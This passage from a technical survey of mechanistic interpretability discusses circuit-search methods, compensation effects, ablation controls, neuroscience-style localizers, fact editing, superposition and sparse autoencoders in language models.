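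Testing a whole circuit requires removing everything else in the model. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a model of protein sequences predicts the start of a protein, set every component outside the proposed circuit to zero and checked whether the circuit could still make the prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing the outside components' activations with corrupted ones instead, and using varied prompts. If the prompts differ only in the name of a landmark, a circuit can pass the test while missing the components that handle other differences.

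### Automated search for circuits

Testing connections one at a time takes a person a long time, so Conmy and colleagues automated the procedure. They treat the network as a graph in which attention heads and blocks of neurons are the nodes, with a connection wherever one node can read another's output. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Take a connection into the current node and replace what it carries with its value from a corrupted run.
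2. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the full network.
3. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise keep it.
4. After testing all of the node's incoming connections, move to an earlier node and repeat.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, for the task of completing a range of years with a later year. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

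In the OR circuit, this loop misses one of two interchangeable parts, and the order of testing decides which. If ACDC tests the connection from A to C first, the output does not change, because B is still there, so ACDC deletes the connection. It then keeps the connection from B, which has become essential. If it had started with B, it would have kept the connection from A. Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on the same task do return different circuits.

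ACDC is also slow, since it has to run the network again for every connection. Its successors estimate all the effects at once from gradients. The gradient of the margin with respect to an activation is the rate at which the margin changes as the activation changes, and a single backward pass through the network gives this rate for every activation. The estimated effect of a patch is

(a_corrupted − a_clean) × ∂m/∂a.

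This works well only if the margin changes at a steady rate. Suppose m equals a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1. If a is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, patching lowers the margin from 1 to 0. But at a = 3 the rate of change is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. A method called EAP-IG corrects for this by averaging the rate at several points between the two runs. Here the rate is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3, and the estimated effect is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

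Other methods learn which connections to keep by training an adjustable switch on each one. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, and that other gradient-based methods are competitive. However, many evaluations can overstate a circuit's accuracy because they keep every outgoing connection of any node in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections.

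Researchers can also search at a finer scale than heads and blocks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues used gradients to trace circuits through individual neurons. They found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

### When other parts compensate

The most closely studied circuit in a language model is one in GPT-2 small that identifies indirect objects. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified three attention heads, which they called name movers, that help write the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the margin between the names by only 0.28, about a tenth of its original value of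 2.57. This understates the name movers' role, because eight backup heads, also found by Wang and colleagues, take over when the name movers are gone. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as removing each alone would in total.

In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues found that later layers often compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one, which they named the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the later layers made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution. The remaining 30 percent is usually noticeable, so compensation tends to reduce a part's measured importance without hiding it completely.

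Backups are harder to find. In an OR circuit, removing B has no effect while A is present, so B looks like a part that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly idle backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact network, in which case no score based only on these measurements can tell them apart. They therefore remove each candidate twice, once from the intact network and once after removing the primary parts, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows.

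They tested whether the method could pick out the eight backup heads from the 133 other heads outside the primary set. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Their method scored 0.94, simple ablation 0.60 and EAP-IG 0.58. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the method was not just finding heads that respond to any disturbance. Using the method in practice requires already knowing the primary parts.

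The word "backup" suggests a spare that waits until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already active in the intact network. They gave four language models true and false statements and identified, in each model, one or two neurons that carry slightly more than half of the effect on its verdict. Instead of just removing these core neurons, they turned the signal down in steps. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the signal for the opposite verdict. At each dose they measured how much a later part r contributed to the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

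E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is what the part contributes without the core's signal, and γ_r is a fixed number that measures how strongly the part responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative γ_r a counterweight because it counteracts the core neurons. Suppose that own_r is 2 and γ_r is −2. In the intact network the part contributes 2 − 2 = 0 and looks inactive. Without the core's signal it contributes 2 and seems to have begun compensating for the loss, although own_r and γ_r have not changed.

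Of the 81 later parts that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between, typically to within 9 percent of a part's range. The contribution of a spare that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then risen. The researchers had selected parts whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. But seven of ten heads they tested in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. These findings are compatible with Gong and colleagues' results, because a counterweight whose two terms cancel would look idle in the intact network.

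If Ahmad and colleagues are right, ablation can still be accurate when other parts of the network compensate. Suppose a core neuron adds 5 to the margin and a counterweight takes away 3 in response. Removing the core neuron lowers the margin by 2, which is how much the finished network depends on it. It would be a mistake to treat this 2 as the neuron's direct contribution, which is 5.

It is less clear why training produces such arrangements. McGrath and colleagues saw the Hydra effect even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts at random during training and so favors networks with spare parts. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in versions of their models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, so the counterweights must come from the original training on text. They may keep a model from becoming overconfident. Training penalizes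 confident mistakes heavily, so a part that tempers a strong signal could reduce the average error, and compensation after ablation would be a side effect. This conjecture does not require training to prepare a network for damage that never occurs.

### How much of a group is necessary

Researchers often remove a whole group of neurons, as the interpretability company Goodfire did in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that Goodfire published in October 2026, describes the experiment and argues that most individual neurons in modern networks are understandable. The model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Goodfire found 18 neurons related to the film using an attribution graph, a map of the estimated influences between neurons on one prompt. Removing them changed the answer to "Simba", the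 hero, and left the probability of "Scar" at 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91.

This is good evidence that the group matters, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary or that no other group would work. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined these questions in smaller models by selecting groups of 12 neurons and testing all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each group. Six neurons in each group had the largest measured effects on the margin, and the other six were the next strongest by a gradient estimate.

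Yavuz first gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and chose 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin between the two answers by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly to the effect of the group. Zeroing the group had a similar effect on rephrased questions and lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten new questions. By the usual standards, Yavuz had found a group of neurons for answering questions about capitals.

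But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question: their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. Zero ablation had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, with no sign that it contained information about Paris or Stockholm. The same neuron was the strongest in all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the order of the answers. The signal may be closer to a background condition than to a component that finds capitals. Similarly, removing a transistor from a microprocessor can stop a video game from running without showing that the transistor is specific to that game.

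Yavuz then tested two-step questions, which are more like the riddle. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model must get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such chains and tested three models on those they answered correctly and with enough confidence. Yavuz patched neurons instead of removing them, replacing their activations with those from the first step alone, the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The table gives effects as multiples of the original margin, so an effect above 1 means the model now ranks the intermediate answer above the final one.

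| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Model prefers the intermediate answer after patching 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answer begins with the intermediate answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Model prefers the intermediate answer after patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that changes the preference, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
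| Chains with two non-overlapping subsets that each change it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Effect of the full group on its own chain, median | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect of the same neurons on other chains, median | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

These neurons are much more specific than those in the capital-city experiment, since they have little effect on other chains even when the patched activations come from those chains' own first steps. Patching also raised the logit of the intermediate answer by about as much as it lowered the logit of the correct one, so it pushed the models towards "Simba" as well as away from "Scar". Some of the effect was disruption, however, since the typical margin still fell by 85 to 92 percent when Yavuz patched the neurons with activations from an unrelated chain.

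The full group was rarely necessary to change the preference. On the *Lion King* chain, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 chains where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

The data fit a simpler explanation than two copies of the same mechanism in these models. The neurons' effects were close to additive, and pairs of neurons rarely interacted strongly. Suppose that patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3.5, any four neurons are enough to change the answer, so the group contains three non-overlapping sets that each do so. If it starts at 8.5, nine are necessary, and any two such sets share at least six neurons. The same neurons can therefore form separate or overlapping sets, depending on the starting margin. Yavuz's results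 show this pattern. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of 15 chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size.

Most neurons here contribute a little, and the number of sufficient subsets depends largely on how confident the model was to begin with. This differs from the redundancy in an OR circuit, where removing either part alone has no effect.

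Yavuz used small models and changed activations only at the last token of the prompt. Selecting neurons by their individual effects may also have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so the results raise questions about that demonstration without refuting it. Changing a handful of neurons may not be enough in general. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

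### Which controls a localization claim needs

The necessary controls depend on how strong the claim is. To show that a group of parts matters on the prompts tested, it is enough to compare it with random parts from the same layers, preferably using many random groups instead of the one per question that Yavuz used. To show that the group carries particular information, a researcher needs to replace its values with values from similar inputs with different content. The capital-city neurons passed every other test but failed this one. Testing new prompts is also necessary but cannot substitute for this control, since a constant signal transfers well to new prompts.

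A claim to have found *the* parts responsible for a behaviour is much harder to support. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that when an ablation changes a model's behaviour, the result is a measured effect of that ablation on those prompts, "not yet a unique localisation". To establish one, researchers would have to patch in both directions, remove everything outside the proposed circuit, and check whether other parts compensate when the primary ones are removed. They should also report which smaller subsets are enough and how large the margin was at the start. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve the behaviour. Even if a circuit passes all these tests, another might pass them too.

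Researchers can test whether they have correctly described what a part does by replacing the part with their description of it, which none of these experiments does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model predict a neuron's activation on each token from a short description of the neuron. They then removed the neuron from a language model and put the predictions in its place. Where the neuron was strongly active, the predictions undid 73 percent of the damage that the researchers judged reversible. A wrong description would be unlikely to do that well, but the test covers only one neuron at a time and only its strong activations.

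## Region-finding tests from neuroscience and how well they hold up

Neuroscientists can seldom remove part of a healthy person's brain to learn what it does, so they identify regions by what they respond to and infer a region's function from the abilities patients lose when disease or injury damages it. Researchers have tried both kinds of inference on language models, where they can remove any part and check whether the inference was right.

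### Finding language units by contrast

A functional localizer is a short experiment that finds a brain region by its responses instead of its anatomical position. To find a person's language network, researchers scan the brain while the person reads sentences and strings of non-words such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". Both require recognizing letters, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. The researchers select the places that respond more to the sentences, then test what else those places respond to. This test needs new material because, among thousands of places, some will respond more to the original sentences by chance.

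AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran this localizer on 18 language models. A unit in their study is one number in the residual stream at the output of one layer, so a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and ranked the units by a standard statistic:

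t = (mean_S − mean_N) / √(s_S²/240 + s_N²/240)

Here mean_S and mean_N are a unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, and s_S and s_N are the standard deviations. If a unit averages 1.3 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 in both conditions, its t is 3.3. If another unit averages 1.1 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both, its t is 5.5, so it ranks higher although its difference is only a third as large. The ranking favors units whose responses differ consistently between the two conditions, whether or not the network uses that difference.

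To find out whether the models use these units, AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top 0.125 to 1 percent of them in ten models. For comparison, they removed equally large random sets of the remaining units, three for each model. Removing the top 0.125 percent lowered scores on three language benchmarks by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With the top 1 percent removed, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with random units removed it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". In the separate test of their responses, the selected units also behaved as expected, responding most strongly to new sentences, less to scrambled sentences or sentences with made-up content words, and more to natural language than to equations or computer code.

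This is strong evidence that the units matter for language, but it provides little evidence about which operations they perform. A model reduced to gibberish will fail any grammar test, regardless of what it has learned. A narrower contrast can support a more specific claim. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) localized units for 67 syntactic phenomena in seven models and found that the units causally support the models' performance on syntax.

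### Reasoning and theory of mind

The same approach has worked much less well for other abilities. Neuroscientists have localizers for two more brain networks. One network is active during demanding tasks, and its localizer contrasts hard with easy arithmetic. The other supports theory of mind, the ability to reason about what people believe and want. Its localizer contrasts stories in which a character has a false belief with stories in which a photograph or map is out of date. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep an old state of affairs apart from the current one, but only the false-belief stories involve someone's mind.

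AlKhamissi and colleagues used both localizers on ten models. They found the expected pattern of damage for demanding tasks in only three models, and for theory of mind in only four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then tested eleven language models and five models that also accept images. It compared removing the most active 1 percent of units with two controls, removing random units and removing the least active ones. Removing the most active units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any benchmark, and on one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing units selected for arithmetic did more damage than removing units selected for theory of mind, so the theory-of-mind localizer had not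 found a set of units specialized for theory of mind in these models.

The brain localizer uses only ten stories of each kind, which may be too few for a language model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) therefore generated 100 new items for each condition, in four sets that cover false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral intent. Averaged over 20 models and eight versions of the localizer, removing the selected units lowered performance on theory of mind. But the effect was 0.25 on the scale of the paper's statistical model, only 0.06 more than the effect of removing the least active units, so most of the drop was not specific to the selected units. When the eight localizers were analysed separately, only three clearly or marginally beat this control.

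Removing the selected units also did similar damage to entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that reasoning about minds may share mechanisms with this more basic skill. If so, "theory of mind" may be too coarse a description of what the units do, much as "speech" was too coarse for Broca's area.

### What a dissociation shows

Neuroscientists often use dissociations, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another, as evidence for separate systems. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite patients with damage confined to the language areas, who lose much of their language but can still do arithmetic, reason and understand what other people believe. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) defines formal linguistic competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns, as what the human language network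 computes. This definition relies on the network's selectivity for language.

A single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task but spares another, may reflect only a difference in how fragile the two tasks are. Suppose tasks A and B both use the same 100 identical parts, and A needs at least 90 of them working while B needs at least 50. Removing any 20 parts makes A fail but not B, even though no part is specialized for either task.

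A double dissociation adds the reverse case, in which damage somewhere else impairs B and spares A. The shared pool cannot produce this, because any loss large enough to stop B would also stop A. Each task must therefore depend on something the other does not need. The tasks may still share many parts, however. If A needs parts 1 to 60 and B needs parts 41 to 100, then removing parts 1 to 10 stops only A and removing parts 91 to 100 stops only B, even though the tasks share 20 of the 60 parts that each needs. A double dissociation also does not show what operation any part performs.

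In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found double dissociations in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the answer, rather than comparing responses, and did this with pairs of nearly identical problems such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with values from the altered version of each problem, and measured accuracy on every other task.

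| Domain of the task used to select neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Drop in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Differences in how fragile the domains are cannot explain this pattern, since performance in each domain drops most when its own neurons are removed. Shared vocabulary might explain it, because social problems mention people and physical ones mention materials. Han and colleagues tested this by running the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 differs from the larger models in many other ways, so this control is not decisive on its own, but direct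 controls for similarity between prompts also suggested that shared vocabulary does not explain the pattern.

However, the top neurons of two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9 percent on average, compared with 3.0 percent across domains. Most of a task's top neurons are therefore not shared even with related tasks, so the four domains are not compact modules.

The language result also seems to conflict with *The LLM Language Network*, which reports that a model without its language units cannot do any task presented in words. The results probably differ because the two teams selected units that do different things, although both sets could be called "language units". Contrasting sentences with non-words finds units that the model needs to process text at all. Contrasting "the key is" with "the keys are" finds neurons that handle a grammatical distinction, and a model can add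 two numbers without those.

### The same tests on a microprocessor

In the brain, such inferences can't be checked against a known right answer. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about two ways to study a radio. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, while a biologist would get a hundred radios, remove a transistor from each and note which ones buzz.

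Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a serious version of this experiment. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, with about 3,500 transistors whose connections and functions engineers fully understand. They treated starting up each of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour" of the processor. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

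Of the transistors, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two, and 186 for only one. These last transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, which the games happen to use differently. A careless researcher could still label some of them Donkey Kong transistors and others Space Invaders transistors, and cite double dissociations as support.

Jonas and Kording also recorded the activity of every transistor and applied other standard analyses:

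- Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in different areas of the chip showed distinct rhythms, like those of brain regions. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- A method that infers influence from whether one area's past activity helps predict another's found some real connections. It also missed an obvious one during Pitfall, from the circuit that holds results back to the processor's registers.
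- A method that summarizes all the activity in six patterns recovered the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing. Neither explains how the processor computes.

Jonas and Kording leave open the possibility that such methods could work on the processor. They say they would have learned far more from lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. A theory would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. They also suggest methods for finding hierarchical structure or comparing several processors.

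The first suggestion fits the evidence from language models. Han and colleagues' paired problems come closer to isolating one operation than a false-belief story does, and they gave much clearer results, though the studies differ in other ways too. A processor is also an unusually hard case for localization. The instructions that make Donkey Kong different from Space Invaders are in the games' memory, outside the chip, so the chip contains no Donkey Kong part to find. A neural network stores what it has learned in the same weights that do the computing. The processor study therefore shows that a double dissociation can be badly misleading about function, but not how often this happens in neural networks.

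### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers can also test a localization by editing the network. If they know where it stores a fact, they should be able to change the fact there. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to a model's representation of the subject, so that the model could no longer complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and then restored the clean activations of a few layers at a time. On average, restoring the blocks of neurons in early to middle layers had the largest effects. Meng and colleagues then built ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one such block. ROME worked very well, which seemed to confirm the localization.

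Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two results agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a false one at nine different layers. They measured the tracing effect as the share of the true answer's lost probability that restoring a layer recovers, and compared it with

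edit success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities of the new, false answer before and after the edit.

Edits at layer 6, ROME's usual site, did not work better for the facts that tracing locates there, though they should have if the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

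Those percentages exaggerate the point somewhat, because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. On average, the choice of layer now explained 58.5 percent of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with fine-tuning methods when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which is the goal most similar to tracing.

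Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and only some happen to do so. All layers write to the same residual stream, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Editing therefore shows where a change can alter the answer, which may not be where tracing finds the fact's information during an ordinary run. They do not think their result makes tracing wrong, but it does mean that a successful edit is poor confirmation of what tracing found.

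In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted methods for training a model's behaviour to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one case where the evidence for a localization looked strong, the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the full model. A successful edit at the proposed site is therefore evidence for the localization only if equally well-chosen edits elsewhere do worse.

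The relation between tracing and editing may also depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation in Dream was 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream is probably not due to an error specific to tracing. The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who compared different facts at the same layer rather than different layers.

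Localization may be more useful for limiting an edit's side effects. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared edits to facts about athletes when the places to edit were chosen using knowledge of the mechanism that recalls such facts, using causal tracing, or without localization. Choosing by hand from the known mechanism preserved the model's other abilities best. On a more varied set of facts, however, the choice made little difference to the model's score on a test of general knowledge. This is modest evidence that knowing what a part does helps more than knowing only that it has an effect.

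### Adding an account of the task and the algorithm

Several neuroscientists think interpretability researchers are repeating a mistake from neuroscience. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that many studies find a part with a causal effect and treat that as a complete explanation, without specifying what the part does. They suggest that editing results like those of Hase and colleagues could arise because researchers never spelled out the steps by which the model recalls a fact, and so assigned the wrong operation to the blocks of neurons.

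Vilas and colleagues and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) both recommend the neuroscientist David Marr's approach, which separates three questions about a system. He and colleagues illustrate it with a cash register. The computational question is what the register computes, which is a sum. The algorithmic question is how it computes the sum. It might use decimal numbers, adding the last digits first and carrying when a sum reaches ten. The implementational question is what carries out these steps, perhaps gears or silicon circuits. He and colleagues ask researchers to state which question each claim answers, and they think researchers have most neglected the computational question. A localizer helps answer the implementational one.

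Vilas and colleagues apply the approach to factual recall, where the task is to complete a triple such as (France, capital, ?). One possible algorithm raises the scores of everything associated with France, raises the scores of everything that is a capital, combines the two sets of scores and picks the highest, "Paris". They add a level of basic operations between algorithm and implementation. Here the operation is a memory that detects a pattern and returns the information stored with it, which blocks of neurons can implement. This account makes predictions that a location alone does not. For example, some weights in the block should respond to the subject's tokens, and the matching output weights should promote facts about that subject.

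Vilas and colleagues want researchers to test such predictions against rival mechanisms and untrained models, and to check whether the mechanism stays the same across kinds of facts, training runs and model sizes. They also recommend trying the methods on systems of known design, as Jonas and Kording did, to learn whether they would reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. Most of the localizer studies discussed here lack this check. A researcher could build one network with a known theory-of-mind circuit and one without, then test whether the localizer finds the circuit in the first and see what it returns for the second.

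The levels give no guidance on which algorithm to propose, and an elegant account of a task can be wrong about the network. But some questions about location make no sense until someone has defined the task. He and colleagues give the example of whether a model's intention to deceive is in one place or spread across the network. A localizer for that intention would need pairs of cases that differ only in whether the model is deceiving, and researchers can't construct those pairs without first deciding what separates a lie from a mistake in a language model.

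## Splitting a network's activity into features

Most localization experiments use the parts that the architecture supplies, such as neurons and attention heads. But many neurons are poor candidates for components because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers cannot tell from its activation alone which of the four the model has encountered, and ablating it can disturb the processing of all of them.

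*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures how hard neurons are to describe. An AI model wrote a description of each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used it to guess which of 20 new passages activate the neuron. In a small ordinary transformer, 56.5 percent of the guesses were right, compared with 50 percent by chance. In a wider model that keeps only the strongest activations, 86.6 percent were right. An ordinary model of the same width scored 66.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from sparsity. Neurons in large modern models may be easier to understand than these, as Cammarata's essay argues, but many researchers have looked for a better unit than the neuron.

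### Superposition

One likely cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition. A layer can store more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which for simplicity may be negative, and has to store three features. Three directions in a plane are furthest apart at 120 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

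d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the layer's activations are x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃. A later neuron can read a feature by using its direction as weights. For two directions of length 1, using one as weights on the other gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Any two of these three directions have a cosine similarity of −0.5, so each active feature interferes with the other two, lowering their readings by half its strength.

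| Features active at strength 1 | Activations | Readings of the three features | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the ReLU removes the interference completely. With two active, both readings are half what they should be, and with three, all the readings are zero. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1 percent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the share is 57 percent. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of dimensions a layer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number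 of features, as long as few are active at once. This result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.

A neuron can have several meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations that each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it is on in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although no directions overlap. From this argument and their own failed attempts, Bricken and colleagues concluded that training a language model to be sparse could not make its neurons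 fully understandable. The 86.6 percent in *Sparse Transformer* suggests that sparse training can still help a lot.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues instead decomposed an ordinary model after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

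The encoder computes how active each feature is. For a list of activations x, feature i has the activation

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ),

where eᵢ is the feature's list of encoder weights, the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and b and cᵢ are learned constants. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

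Training adjusts all of these weights and constants to lower the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the reconstructed ones. The sparsity term penalizes the total activation of the features. The directions must have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling a direction's length and halving its feature's activation.

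Researchers choose λ and the dictionary size m. A higher λ makes fewer features active but worsens the reconstruction. It also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature activations. If x is exactly d₁ and b is zero, the loss for using that feature alone is (1 − f₁)² + λf₁, which is lowest at f₁ = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. A TopK autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest feature activations, but it uses the same k for simple and complicated inputs. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

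A larger dictionary improves the reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results for autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. Enlarging the dictionary from 768 to 98,304 features cut the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active features rose only from 35 to 44.

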